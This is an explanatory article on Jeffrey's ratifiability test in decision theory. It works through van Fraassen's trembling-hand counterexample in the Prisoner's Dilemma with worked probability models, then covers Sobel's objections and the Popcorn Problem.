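# The trembling-hand counterexample to ratifiability: when carrying out a decision is evidence about another agent

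## What is a ratifiable decision, and why did Jeffrey require one?

Ratifiability is a test for choices in decision theory, the study of how a rational person should act when some of the facts are uncertain. A decision to perform an act is ratifiable if the act looks at least as good as every alternative, supposing that one has finally decided to perform it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey defended the idea in "The Logic of Decision Defended" (1981) and gave it a section in the second edition of his book *The Logic of Decision* (1983). He wanted to fix a flaw in his earlier theory, which sometimes favoured an act merely because it would be evidence of something good. He used the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma between two people who think alike. A variant of this dilemma, which Bas van Fraassen suggested to him, later became the best-known problem for the test.

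### The dilemma

The police hold two prisoners in separate cells. Jeffrey calls them Alma and Boris in his later chapter *Decision*. Each can confess or stay silent, they can't communicate, and each cares only about the length of their own sentence. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, reports Jeffrey's treatment of the dilemma with the values below. These are Alma's prison terms written as negative numbers, so higher is better.

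| | Boris confesses | Boris stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Alma confesses** | -4 | 0 |
| **Alma stays silent** | -10 | -1 |

If Boris confesses, Alma does better to confess too (-4 against -10). If he stays silent, she still does better to confess (0 against -1). In decision theory, one act dominates another when it has the better outcome in every possible state of the world, so confessing dominates silence for Alma. Boris faces the same table with the names swapped, so it dominates for him too. Yet if both confess, they get -4 each, which is worse than the -1 each they would get if both stayed silent.

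Dominance reasoning can mislead, even though it looks conclusive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he should not study. Not studying does dominate when the states are "pass" and "fail", but his reasoning ignores the fact that studying makes passing more likely. A usable decision theory has to let the probability of a state depend on the act, and the dispute behind ratifiability is about which kind of dependence should count.

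### Desirability, and the case for silence

In the first edition of *The Logic of Decision*, in 1965, Jeffrey let conditional probabilities do this work. Joyce, in the biographical entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, gives the formula for the desirability of an act A:

Des(A) = Σ P(S | A) × Des(A & S)

The sum runs over the possible states S. P(S | A), the probability of S given A, is the probability of S and A divided by the probability of A. These probabilities are the agent's degrees of belief. An act's desirability is the average value of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the act. Jeffrey's 1965 rule was to choose an act with the highest desirability.

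The rule handles the student's case easily. Suppose he values passing at 10 and studying at −1, and gives himself a 90 per cent chance of passing if he studies and 40 per cent if he does not. Studying then has a desirability of 8 and not studying has a desirability of 4, so the rule favours studying. Leonard Savage's older theory weights outcomes by unconditional probabilities. If one applies it naively to the states "pass" and "fail", not studying comes out ahead by 1 whatever the probability of passing.

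Now suppose that Alma and Boris think alike and know it. In *Decision* Jeffrey takes over a comparison from Douglas Hofstadter: two bright children work separately on the same arithmetic problem, and each has good reason to expect their answers to agree before either knows what the answer is. A child's own result is evidence about the other's, though neither child influences the other. Alma's act is evidence about Boris's in just this way. If she treats it as a nearly certain clue, then her confessing goes with his confessing and her silence with his silence, and the calculation is short:

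- Des(stay silent) is very nearly -1.
- Des(confess) is very nearly -4.

Silence has the higher desirability, even though confessing dominates it. Let p be the probability that Boris does the same as Alma, whichever act she performs. Silence is then worth -p - 10(1 - p) and confessing is worth -4p, so silence is worth more when p exceeds 10/13, about 77 per cent. At 90 per cent, silence is worth -1.9 and confessing is worth -3.6.

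### Why Jeffrey thought this bad advice

Alma's silence has no effect on whether Boris confesses. Staying silent adds six years to her sentence if he confesses and one year if he doesn't. Its only merit is as a welcome sign that Boris will stay silent too. Jeffrey came to think that a sign of something the agent cannot affect is no reason to act, and that each prisoner should confess.

That is also the verdict of causal decision theory, which holds that one should choose an act for what it would bring about and ignore correlations it does not cause. Evidential decision theory, of which Jeffrey's 1965 rule is the standard version, holds that one should choose the act whose performance would be the best news, judged by probabilities conditional on the act. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, calls the two quantities "act value" and "news value" and remarks that they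 usually coincide to a great extent. They coincide for the student, whose studying is good news about the exam because it helps him pass.

They differ in the prisoners' case. Alma cannot influence Boris, so a causal theorist uses the same probability, q, that he confesses whichever act she chooses. Confessing is then worth -4q to her, and silence is worth -10q - (1 - q). Confessing is better by 1 + 5q, which is positive for every q, so the causal theorist can conclude that Alma should confess without knowing how likely Boris is to do so.

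The dilemma between like-minded prisoners is a Newcomb problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb, whom Robert Nozick credited with the original puzzle when he published it in 1969. In that puzzle, an agent may take either an opaque box alone or both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. Taking both boxes dominates, since it adds $1,000 whatever the predictor did, but taking one is much better news because it is strong evidence that the opaque box holds $1,000,000. Boris's act has the same role in Alma's decision as the prediction has in this one.

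Some philosophers accept the evidential answer in these cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their main argument is that people who take one box end up richer than people who take two, and causal theorists reply that the puzzle is an odd case that rewards irrationality. The same arguments can be made about the prisoners, because two like-minded people who stay silent serve a quarter of the time that two who confess serve. Rabinowicz (1985), in *Om ratifikationismen*, notes that Jeffrey knew about the worse joint result but did not count it against his new rule. Jeffrey agreed with the causal theorists' answer but disagreed with them about how to reach it.

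### What was wrong with simply going causal

The obvious repair was to put causation into the formula, as several philosophers did around 1980. According to Joyce's entry, this was "anathema" to Jeffrey. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, similarly says that Jeffrey built the original system to handle cases where states depend on acts, and to do so without causally loaded concepts.

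Jeffrey had a reason beyond distaste for the word "cause" to keep causation out of his theory. In Savage's theory, the answer can change with how one divides the world into states, as the student's case shows. To get sensible results, one has to pick states that the agent can't influence, and picking them already takes a judgment about what causes what. Jeffrey's formula gives an act the same desirability however one divides up the states. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, calls this property partition invariance and holds that every reasonable theory of rational choice must have it. He also thinks that causal decision theory itself needs Jeffrey's theory as its basic account of rational desire. To keep partition invariance, Jeffrey looked for a way to reach "confess" that used only probabilities and desirabilities.

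### Decision and performance

Jeffrey distinguished a decision from its performance, which people don't usually separate in ordinary speech. The decision is the agent's final choice of an act, and the performance is the act the agent actually does. Alma may decide to confess and then, for some reason, not confess.

A failure to carry out a decision has to be a slip, meaning a performance that differs from the final decision. In Jeffrey's examples, which Sobel quotes, death or a stroke might keep Alma from confessing after she had decided to, and a secret dose of sodium pentothal, a drug once popular as a truth serum, might make her start confessing after she had decided to stay silent. A change of mind is not a slip, because if Alma decides to confess and then decides to stay silent instead, silence is her final decision.

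Alma is nearly certain that she will do whatever she decides to do, but Jeffrey's test requires that she not be entirely certain. The test evaluates performing one act given a decision to perform another, which uses probabilities conditional on that slip. If the slip has probability zero, these conditional probabilities are undefined because their denominator is zero, and the test can't be applied. Rabinowicz points this out and finds the requirement questionable. He argues that we can admit that any decision may fail without admitting that the failure may lead to any alternative act whatever. Can a person who has finally decided to stay at home this evening fail by going to the cinema instead, without having changed his mind? The worry seems less pressing for the prisoners. A prisoner who loses the power of speech stays silent whatever she had decided, and the drug can cause the opposite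 slip.

### The test

Write a* for the decision to do a. Alma supposes that she has made this decision, adjusts all her probabilities to fit, and then compares the acts she might perform. For any act b, the desirability of b given the decision a* is

Des(b | a*) = Σ P(S | b & a*) × Des(b & S)

This is the 1965 formula with one more item behind the bar. It takes for granted that the outcome depends on what the agent does and on the state, and that the decision adds no cost or benefit of its own. The decision a* is ratifiable if and only if

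Des(a | a*) ≥ Des(b | a*) for every alternative b.

A decision passes the test even if an alternative ties with it. The agent runs the test separately for each decision open to her, with a new supposition each time. Jeffrey gave the name "ratificationism" to the doctrine that the acts worth choosing are the ratifiable ones. His motto for it was "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

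The definition alone does not imply that Alma should confess. That also depends on what she thinks her performance would show once her decision is given. Jeffrey stipulates that, on each hypothesis about the decision, each prisoner "sees his own performance as predictively irrelevant to the other's". This is plausible enough. Alma's act is evidence about Boris's because the two of them reason alike, and her decision already reflects that reasoning. Once she knows her decision, whether she carries it out is evidence about her nerves or her blood vessels, but not about Boris. The usual term for this is that her decision "screens off" her performance from his.

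Given this stipulation, if Alma has decided to confess, Boris has almost certainly confessed too, and he is just as likely to have confessed if she slips and says nothing. Confessing then gives her -4 and silence -10. If she has instead decided to stay silent, Boris is almost certainly silent too, and remains so even if a drug makes her confess. Silence then gives her -1 and confessing 0.

| Decision supposed | What Boris almost certainly does | Desirability of confessing | Desirability of silence | Ratifiable? |
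|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confess | Confesses | -4 | -10 | Yes |
| Stay silent | Stays silent | 0 | -1 | No |

The old argument for silence compared the -1 at the lower right of this table with the -4 at the upper left. Those values are in different rows, so they rest on different suppositions about the decision and therefore on different expectations about Boris. The new test compares acts only within a row, where the expectation about Boris is fixed, and in either row the dominant act has the higher value.

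For the same reason, the result does not depend on treating a match as certain. If the decision makes a match 99 per cent probable, the upper row becomes -3.96 for confessing against -9.91 for not confessing, and the lower row becomes -0.04 against -1.09. The margin in favour of confessing is again 1 + 5q, where q is now the probability that Boris confesses given Alma's decision. Supposing a different decision changes q, but no value of q makes the margin negative. Causal decision theory gives the same formula, though Jeffrey reaches it without mentioning causes.

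Rabinowicz treats Newcomb's problem the same way. If the agent has decided to take only the opaque box, the million is very probably there, and taking both boxes would yield $1,000 more. If the agent has decided to take both, the million is very probably missing, and the visible $1,000 is better than nothing. Taking both boxes is therefore the only ratifiable choice. Rabinowicz adds the general result that when a decision screens off the performance in this way, and the agent is sure of having no influence over the states, the test always selects a dominant act if there is one.

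### The gain and the price

Jeffrey hoped to give the causal theorist's answer using only what an evidential theorist already had, namely probabilities, desirabilities and the operation of supposing something true. For this reason, Sobel calls the revision relatively conservative. But it adds one new primitive, decisions as things "distinct from and prior to actions". Jeffrey's 1965 theory needed only acts, which he treated as propositions that an agent can make true at will. Once slips are possible, acts no longer quite fit that description, because an agent can decide to confess and then fail to do so.

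The change also leaves some choices without an answer, because an agent may have no ratifiable option. In an example from Skyrms, a mean demon predicts the agent's choice and arranges matters to hurt her. If the demon foresaw the first act, the first act brings -50 and the second 0. If it foresaw the second, the second brings -100 and the first 0. Whichever act she supposes she has decided on, the other looks better. Jeffrey guessed that only an agent with somehow pathological beliefs or desires could be in this position. Rabinowicz could not see why he thought so, and pointed out that Allan Gibbard and William Harper had described a similar case in 1978.

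Commentators also differ about how the ratifiability test fits with the older rule, "maximize desirability". On Sobel's reading, "make ratifiable decisions" replaces that rule, while Joyce's entry describes a two-stage procedure in which the agent discards the unratifiable acts and then maximizes desirability among the rest. Both readings give the same result for Alma because she has exactly one ratifiable act.

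Alma's case depends much more on the stipulation about slips. Confessing is ratifiable because deciding to confess and then staying silent has a value of -10, though Alma is nearly certain she will never do this. The value is -10 only because she would still expect Boris to confess if she found herself staying silent against her own decision.

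## How can correlated slips make silence the ratifiable choice?

Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, suggested a version of the story in which the outside influences that would keep one prisoner from confessing, after deciding to, are likely to work on the other prisoner too, "and to the same effect". This would change what Alma expects. Jeffrey reports this version on page 20 of the 1983 edition, in a sentence that Sobel quotes.

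Suppose the only thing at all likely to stop Alma from talking is a gas leak that would leave everyone in the building unable to speak. She has decided to confess and is nearly certain that both she and Boris will. She then imagines that she has said nothing after all. In Jeffrey's original story, she would attribute her silence to something in her own body, such as a stroke, and would still expect Boris to confess. Here she would attribute it to the gas, which would have silenced Boris too. She would therefore expect her unplanned silence to bring a sentence of one year, instead of the ten she would expect in Jeffrey's story.

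The rest of the dilemma stays as it was. The gas doesn't change Alma's mind, so her silence counts as a slip.

### Sobel's two tables

Sobel supplies the probabilities missing from Jeffrey's sentence, using only "nearly 1" and "nearly 0", in one table for each decision Alma might suppose. The table below combines the two tables and adds the value of each act.

| Decision supposed | Act performed | Probability that Boris confesses | Probability that Boris stays silent | Desirability |
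|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confess | Confess | nearly 1 | nearly 0 | about -4 |
| Confess | Stay silent | nearly 0 | nearly 1 | about -1 |
| Stay silent | Confess | nearly 1 | nearly 0 | about -4 |
| Stay silent | Stay silent | nearly 0 | nearly 1 | about -1 |

Only the two middle rows, where Alma slips, differ from Jeffrey's original case, in which their values were -10 and 0. With the new values, the decision to confess fails the test, because if we suppose Alma has decided to confess, silence looks better (-1 against -4). The decision to stay silent passes by the same margin. Jeffrey was still sure that Alma ought to confess, so in his view the test now gave the wrong answer.

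The upper and lower halves of the table are the same. Once Alma knows what she has done, knowing what she had decided tells her nothing more about Boris. The performance therefore screens off the decision, which is the reverse of what Jeffrey needed. Supposing a decision makes no difference to the comparison of acts, so the calculation is the same as under his 1965 rule and gives the same answer.

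Alma can't remove the correlation by knowing her own mind better, for a reason Armendt gives. If Boris's choice resembles hers only because they have similar beliefs and desires and reason in similar ways, then once she is fully aware of her own beliefs, desires and reasoning, her choice gives her no further evidence about him. But she does not think that a slip depends on any of these. It comes from outside, after the reasoning is over, so she can't know through self-knowledge whether she will slip. Rabinowicz describes the same fault by noting that an agent may regard her decision as a slightly worse sign of the state of the world than the act itself. The act then still provides some evidence after she has taken the decision into account, and the test counts that evidence in the act's favour.

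Jeffrey's quoted sentence covers only influences that prevent a confession. Sobel adds that something similar "presumably" holds for influences that bring about a confession despite a decision to stay silent. The lower half of the table depends on this assumption.

### Where the name comes from

The economist Reinhard Selten popularized the game theory term "trembling hand" in a 1975 article on equilibrium points, which are combinations of strategies where no player would gain by changing only their own. Some equilibria hold only if the players are certain that nobody will ever make a mistake. Selten therefore assumed that each player's hand may tremble and pick an unintended move with some small probability. He kept only the equilibria that can survive such mistakes as their probability shrinks towards zero.

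It is unclear who first used the phrase "trembling hand" for van Fraassen's case. In the passage that Sobel quotes, Jeffrey writes of "extraneous influences". Armendt writes of slips, and neither Skyrms nor Rabinowicz uses Selten's phrase. By the early 1990s there was at least some overlap between the literatures on ratifiability and trembling hands. Shin (1991), in *A reconstruction of Jeffrey's notion of ratifiability in terms of counterfactual beliefs*, cites Selten's article. Tilley (1994), in *Accounting for the "Tragedy" in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses the notion of a trembling-hand equilibrium to ask which feature of the payoffs leads rational players to an outcome that both like less than mutual cooperation.

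Jeffrey's test runs into trouble in this counterexample because a single disturbance affects both players' actions. The name "trembling hand" is therefore slightly misleading, since Selten's players tremble independently, and independent trembles do the test no harm.

### A model with a common push

"Nearly 1" doesn't specify how strong the correlation has to be, but an example with invented figures can show this. Suppose that the two prisoners' decisions always match, and that Alma has decided to confess, so Boris has too. A common push, like the gas, makes both of them stay silent whatever they have decided, and has a probability of 0.009. A lone slip affects one prisoner while the other acts as decided, and each prisoner has a probability of 0.001 of slipping alone.

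| What happens after both decide to confess | Probability | Alma | Boris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither slips | 0.989 | Confesses | Confesses |
| Common push towards silence | 0.009 | Silent | Silent |
| Alma alone slips | 0.001 | Silent | Confesses |
| Boris alone slips | 0.001 | Confesses | Silent |

Alma carries out her decision 99 times in 100, so this is still someone who nearly always does what she has decided to do. She is silent in the second and third rows only, which together have a probability of 0.010. Let r be the probability that Boris slips too, given that Alma has slipped. Here

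r = 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.001) = 0.9.

Given her decision alone, the probability that Boris stays silent is 0.010, from the second and fourth rows. If she also learns that she has stayed silent herself, it rises to 0.9. Her decision was good evidence of what Boris would do, but it didn't indicate whether a common push had happened. Her own silence is strong evidence that one had.

The desirabilities follow directly. If she stays silent after deciding to confess, she has a 90 per cent chance of one year in prison and a 10 per cent chance of ten:

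Des(stay silent | decided to confess) = 0.9 × (-1) + 0.1 × (-10) = -1.9.

If she confesses as she decided, Boris almost certainly confesses too. The small chance that he slips alone raises the expected value of confessing only from -4 to -3.996. Silence has a much higher expected value, so the decision to confess is not ratifiable.

Now suppose that both have decided to stay silent, and that pushes towards confessing are as common as pushes towards silence were. Perhaps someone may have put a truth drug in the water supply. If Alma confesses against her decision, there is a 90 per cent chance that Boris is confessing as well:

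Des(confess | decided to stay silent) = 0.9 × (-4) + 0.1 × 0 = -3.6.

Staying silent as she decided is worth about -1.01. So silence is ratifiable, and it is the only decision that is.

### Why rarer slips do not help

It is tempting to reply that all this hangs on accidents which hardly ever happen, and that a prisoner with steadier nerves could ignore them. To see whether that is right, divide both of the probabilities by 1,000. A common push against Alma's decision now has a probability of 0.000009, a lone slip has a probability of 0.000001, and she fails to do what she decided once in 100,000 times. The chance that Boris has slipped, if she has, is

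r = 0.000009 / (0.000009 + 0.000001) = 0.9,

exactly as before. After a decision to confess, silence is still worth -1.9. After a decision to stay silent, confessing is still worth -3.6. The acts she decided on move even closer to -4 and -1, so the verdict stands.

This is because the test evaluates the act Alma decided against by supposing that she has slipped. That means dividing by the probability of a slip, so the result doesn't depend on how small that probability is. The calculation then uses the share of her slips in which Boris also slips, which depends only on the ratio of common pushes to lone slips.

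Lowering that ratio without changing the total can make confessing the only ratifiable decision again. Suppose a common push has a probability of 0.001 and a lone slip 0.009. Alma still slips one time in 100, as in the first version, but r is now 0.1. If she decides to confess, silence is worth 0.1 × (-1) + 0.9 × (-10) = -9.1, against about -4 for confessing. If she decides to stay silent, confessing is worth -0.4, against about -1.1 for silence.

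Making slips rarer doesn't avoid the problem either. The test selects silence however small their probability, as long as r stays at 0.9, and it can't be applied when the probability is zero. So Jeffrey could not treat the possibility of slips as a mere technical requirement, because the test's result depends on what Alma believes about why they happen.

### How strong the correlation has to be

We assume from here on that slips are so rare that an act Alma decided on is worth almost exactly -4 or -1. We still assume that the decisions match and that r is the same for slips in both directions. Two comparisons then determine which decisions are ratifiable.

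Once Alma has decided to confess, the value of confessing is -4 and the value of silence is -r - 10(1 - r), or -10 + 9r. Confessing is ratifiable if its value is at least as high as that of silence, which is true when r is at most 2/3.

After deciding to stay silent, she compares the value of silence, which is -1, with the value of confessing, which is -4r. Silence is ratifiable if r is at least 1/4.

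| r | Silence after deciding to confess (against -4) | Confessing after deciding on silence (against -1) | Ratifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | -9.1 | -0.4 | Confessing only |
| 0.5 | -5.5 | -2 | Both |
| 0.9 | -1.9 | -3.6 | Silence only |

So only confessing is ratifiable below 1/4, both decisions are ratifiable from 1/4 to 2/3, and only silence is ratifiable above 2/3. Silence becomes ratifiable once common pushes are a third as frequent as lone slips, and confessing stops being ratifiable once common pushes are more than twice as frequent as lone slips.

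Van Fraassen's case therefore needs a stronger influence on Boris than Jeffrey's wording suggests. If an influence "likely" to work on Boris did so only 60 per cent of the time, silence would be worth -4.6 and confessing -4, so confessing would still pass the test. The required probability is still lower than the 10/13 that the old rule needed before it favoured silence, because the doubt about whether Boris would do the same now affects only the act that Alma decided against, rather than both acts.

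In the middle range, where both decisions are ratifiable, the result also depends on how one chooses between them. On Sobel's reading of Jeffrey, either is acceptable. On the two-stage reading in Joyce's entry, Alma should next compare their desirabilities. As long as she thinks she is much more likely to decide on silence than to slip into it, silence is worth about -1 overall and confessing about -4, so she should choose silence. On this reading, the doctrine recommends silence, the answer Jeffrey thought wrong, from r = 1/4 upwards, and the counterexample needs much less correlation than it first appears to.

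In the middle range, it may be that neither decision is ratifiable. Consider a version in which a prisoner who stays silent while the other confesses gets four and a half years, both get four if both confess, both get two if both stay silent, and a lone confessor goes free. This is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the same two comparisons now show that confessing is ratifiable only up to r = 1/5 and silence only from r = 1/2. At r = 1/3, if Alma decides to confess, silence is worth about -3.7 and confessing -4. If she decides to stay silent, confessing is worth about -1.3 and silence -2. She has no ratifiable decision, because each one makes the other act look better.

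### Slips in one direction only

Sobel's "presumably" matters at this point. There is no reason why slips into silence and slips into confessing should be equally well correlated, since gas in the ventilation and a drug in the water are different accidents. So replace r with two numbers and go back to Jeffrey's prison terms. Let u be the probability that Boris stays silent if Alma does so after deciding to confess. Let v be the probability that he confesses if she does so after deciding to stay silent. The first comparison involves only u and the second involves only v, so the thresholds separate:

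| | v below 1/4 | v at least 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| **u no more than 2/3** | Confessing only | Both |
| **u above 2/3** | Neither | Silence only |

By itself, Jeffrey's sentence fixes only u. If the gas is the main danger to a confession, u is high and the decision to confess is not ratifiable. But if only a private dose of some drug could make Alma talk against her decision, v is close to zero. If she then confessed unintentionally, Boris would still be silent and she would go free, which is better than a year in prison, so the decision to stay silent is not ratifiable either.

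That would still be a problem for ratificationism, since confessing dominates and yet the test rejects it. But if the test approved neither act, the choice could perhaps be left to some other rule, whereas with Sobel's addition the test approves the act that Jeffrey took to be a mistake. Sobel doubted that both kinds of common accident are believable in one story. His argument as he sets it out needs both, although the second can be fairly weak, at 1/4.

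### When Boris will confess anyway

So far, Alma's decision has been a nearly perfect guide to Boris's. Suppose instead she learns that he has almost certainly decided to confess, whatever she decides. The accidents have the same probabilities as in the first set of figures: 0.009 for a common push in each direction and 0.001 for a lone slip by each prisoner.

As before, if she decides to confess, Boris has decided to confess too, and her silence would probably mean that the gas had reached both of them. Silence is then worth -1.9, against about -4 for confessing, so confessing isn't ratifiable.

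If she decides to stay silent, Boris will almost certainly confess. Silence is then worth about -9.9, slightly better than the worst outcome of -10 because an accident might silence him. If she slips and confesses, Boris confesses too, whatever caused her slip, and they both get four years. Confessing is therefore worth -4, so silence is not ratifiable either.

Alma therefore has no ratifiable decision. Jeffrey had guessed that this would happen only to agents whose beliefs or desires were somehow pathological, but Alma's do not seem pathological. She wants a short sentence, has reliable information about Boris, and knows that some accidents would affect both of them.

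Without the shared accidents, the case would be easy. Her decision is no evidence about his, so the evidential theorist and the causal theorist should both tell her to confess. Jeffrey's 1965 rule also recommends confessing while she is still undecided. If she thinks she is equally likely to decide either way, she would most likely be silent because she decided to be, and silence is worth about -9.8, against -4 for confessing. The rule favours silence only when she puts the chance of deciding on it below about 0.4 per cent. At that point her silence would most likely involve the gas, so it starts to look like good news.

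Ratifiability puts her in that position from the start, because it requires her to suppose that her decision to confess is already final. Skyrms writes in a note that if the chosen act still has a probability below 1 when deliberation ends, there is plenty of room for a spurious correlation of the Newcomb kind to remain. He describes van Fraassen's case, in which the other prisoner is a clone, as a dramatization of that possibility. Supposing a final decision, which Jeffrey had hoped would remove such correlations, removes only those that work through the decision. The correlations that work through slips remain, and they carry more weight than before, because she can now perform the other act only by slipping.

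### Which correlations the case needs

Van Fraassen's prisoners match in both their decisions and their slips. To check how much the matching decisions contribute, we can make the decisions match less reliably while keeping r at 0.9 in both directions and slips very rare.

Suppose that, given Alma's decision to stay silent, Boris has decided to confess with probability q. Silence is then worth -1 - 9q to Alma. If she confesses by accident, there is a 90% chance that a common push made Boris confess too, and otherwise he confesses with probability q. Confessing is therefore worth -3.6 - 0.4q, so silence remains ratifiable as long as q is at most about 0.30.

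The other comparison works the same way. If Alma's decision to confess leaves a probability p that Boris has decided to confess, then confessing is worth -4p and silence is worth -1 - 0.9p. Confessing fails the test when p is above about 0.32.

So the prisoners need hardly be alike at all. If Boris is 33 per cent likely to confess given that Alma decides to, and 30 per cent likely given that she decides not to, silence is already the only ratifiable decision. With a slightly stronger correlation between slips even this difference becomes unnecessary. Let r be 0.95, and let Boris have a 30 per cent chance of deciding to confess whatever Alma decides:

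- After a decision to confess, confessing is worth -1.2 and silence about -1.14.
- After a decision to stay silent, silence is worth -3.7 and confessing -3.86.

Silence is again the only ratifiable decision, even though Alma's decision gives her no evidence about Boris's. The 1965 rule, applied while she is still undecided, would favour confessing, at about -1.2, over silence, at about -3.7. The revision therefore gives what Jeffrey would call the wrong answer in a case that his original theory gets right.

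The range in which this happens is narrow. At r = 0.95, Boris's chance of deciding to confess has to be between about 28 and 32 per cent, and if r is below 11/12 no such range exists. Matching decisions make van Fraassen's case robust, because with them any r above 2/3 will do. But they can't produce the reversal by themselves, since confessing was still ratifiable for Jeffrey's original prisoners, whose decisions also matched. The reversal requires a link between the slips. Given what Alma has decided, her silence must be a good enough sign of Boris's silence to make confessing look worse, and her confession must be a good enough sign of his to keep silence looking better.

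## Is the case plausible, and are there more natural ones?

Jeffrey called van Fraassen's version of the dilemma "more plausible" than his own. Sobel found this "very doubtful". They disagree about what Alma could reasonably believe if she found she had not done what she decided to do.

### Sobel's doubt

A change of mind is not a slip, so the story can't use the influences that two like-minded people would be most likely to share. A persuasive lawyer or a sudden fear of reprisals might well affect both prisoners, but only by changing their decisions. That leaves events like Jeffrey's strokes and truth drugs, and Sobel thinks it clearly implausible that Alma would expect such things to happen to her if and only if they happened to Boris.

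The counterexample requires less than "if and only if". A shared cause only has to explain more than 2/3 of Alma's slips into silence and at least 1/4 of her slips into confessing. But even 2/3 seems too high for strokes. Almost anything that incapacitates a person will stop her from confessing, including a faint, a seizure or a heart attack, and nearly all of these happen to one person at a time. A shared cause would have to be more than twice as likely as all the causes that affect Alma alone combined.

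Making the other prisoner a clone, as Skyrms does, helps little. Genetically identical people could share a weak blood vessel, but it would also have to give both of them a stroke at the same time. Even if Alma's stroke raised the chance of Boris having one in the same hour from one in a million to one in a thousand, her silence would still be worth about -9.99 to her, hardly different from -10.

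### Why a possible case is enough

Sobel says his rejection of ratificationism depends only on van Fraassen's case being possible and the test giving the wrong answer in it. Jeffrey's doctrine is about which acts are choiceworthy relative to an agent's beliefs and desires, and it puts no limit on how odd those beliefs may be. So it has to work for a prisoner who is convinced, perhaps wrongly, that the building has dangerous gas pipes.

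It would also be awkward for Jeffrey to insist on realistic cases, because he wanted his test to handle Newcomb's problem, which involves an extraordinarily reliable predictor. If gas leaks are too far-fetched to count against the test, it's hard to see why handling Newcomb's problem should count in its favour.

Sobel admits that Jeffrey might disagree with him about this, and the case's plausibility affects how seriously it undermines the test. If the test failed only for people with strange beliefs about gas, it could still be a useful rule of thumb, though it would no longer explain what makes an act choiceworthy. If Jeffrey was right that shared influences are the more plausible kind, the test fails in the ordinary version of the dilemma and works only in a special one.

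### Causes that could reach both prisoners

A shared cause is easier to find if the prisoners don't answer in person. Suppose each presses a key in the cell and one faulty machine records both answers. In a million sessions, the machine loses power 40 times and records silence for both prisoners, whatever they pressed. It jams 10 times and records a confession for both. Mishaps affecting only one prisoner, such as a stroke or a broken key, reverse a given prisoner's answer 5 times in a million in each direction. As before, the prisoners' decisions match.

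If Alma has decided to confess and ends up silent on the record, the cause is a power failure in 40 of 45 cases. Silence is then worth -2 to her, compared with about -4 for confessing. If she has decided to stay silent and ends up with a confession on the record, the machine has jammed in 10 of 15 cases. Confessing is then worth about -2.7, compared with -1 for silence. Silence is therefore the only ratifiable decision, and Alma's beliefs are sensible for someone who has seen the machine's fault log.

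A lost answer may not count as a slip. If the prisoner pressed the key for "confess" and the machine lost her answer, most people would say that she did confess and was unlucky. The example works only if "confessing" means getting a confession on the record. If it means pressing the key, her slips are again no evidence about the other prisoner, and the ratifiability test favours confessing, as Jeffrey wanted.

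Deliberate interference avoids this difficulty. Suppose the prisoners' accomplices have bribed a guard to put a sedative in both cups of coffee. If Alma decided to confess and then found that she couldn't speak, she would suspect the coffee and expect Boris to have drunk it too. Someone would also have to administer Jeffrey's truth drug, and police who wanted Alma to talk would probably want Boris to talk as well. Sobel's doubt is therefore convincing for accidents like strokes, but less so for interference by people who have an interest in both prisoners. The story is still elaborate, because it needs both drugs.

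### The Popcorn Problem

Sobel thought he had a more decisive objection, based on a more plausible case. A man at the cinema badly wants popcorn, but he is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out, so he has decided not to go to the lobby. He is also nearly sure that this cinema flashes the word "POPCORN!!!" on the screen, too briefly for anyone to notice consciously, when and only when there is popcorn for sale. He considers himself highly suggestible, and is nearly sure that he will go for popcorn if and only if the signal influences him to.

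Sobel describes the four outcomes in words. The numbers in brackets are invented so that we can do the calculation.

| | Popcorn | No popcorn |
|---|---|---|
| **Go** | very good (10) | very bad (-10) |
| **Stay** | bad (-3) | so-so (0) |

Neither act dominates the other. Going is better if there is popcorn, and staying is better if there isn't.

Going to the lobby doesn't put popcorn there. If the man gives popcorn a 1 per cent chance, a causal theorist values going at 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × (-10) = -9.8 and staying at -0.03. Sobel thinks it is obvious that the man should stay in his seat. But going would be strong evidence that there is popcorn, because the signal would probably have influenced him to go, so Jeffrey's 1965 rule favours going.

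To apply the ratifiability test, we need to know what the man's acts would be evidence of, given each decision. The next table gives invented beliefs that fit Sobel's description. Each number is how many evenings out of 10,000 the man would expect something to happen.

| | Popcorn | No popcorn |
|---|---|---|
| Decides to go | 57 | 3 |
| Decides to stay, but goes | 38 | 2 |
| Decides to stay, and stays | 5 | 9,895 |

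The table has no row for deciding to go and then staying, because this is too rare to show up in 10,000 evenings. Sobel suggests that only something like a stroke or a truck would stop the man, and neither has anything to do with popcorn.

A decision to go is a sign that the signal has worked on him, so popcorn is 95 per cent likely (57 evenings out of 60). It is still 95 per cent likely if a stroke then keeps him in his seat. If he decides to stay and does stay, there is almost certainly no popcorn. If he decides to stay but goes anyway, the signal is probably responsible, and popcorn is 95 per cent likely (38 evenings out of 40).

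| Decision supposed | Act performed | Probability of popcorn | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Go | 0.95 | 9 |
| Go | Stay | 0.95 | -2.85 |
| Stay | Go | 0.95 | 9 |
| Stay | Stay | 0.0005 | about 0 |

The decision to go is ratifiable and the decision to stay is not, although staying is the sensible thing to do. Given a decision to go, going has an expected utility of 9 and staying has -2.85. Given a decision to stay, staying has an expected utility of about 0 and going has 9.

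### Only one suspicious slip

Why slips happen matters only to the result for staying. Once the man has decided to go, going is worth 9 and staying is worth at most 0, whatever staying shows about the popcorn. With these values, the decision to stay fails the test if going despite that decision is strong enough evidence to make popcorn more than about 50 per cent likely.

This is easier to believe than the equivalent claim about Alma. Many private misfortunes, such as a stroke, could silence a prisoner, so the gas is only one possible explanation. But a stroke wouldn't make a man walk to a lobby and join a queue. If he does this after deciding not to, there are few possible explanations, and he already believes in a signal that has this effect. The opposite slip, deciding to go but not going, only has to be an ordinary misfortune. Sobel therefore claims that ratificationism fails in popcorn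 problems precisely when one fills in the details naturally.

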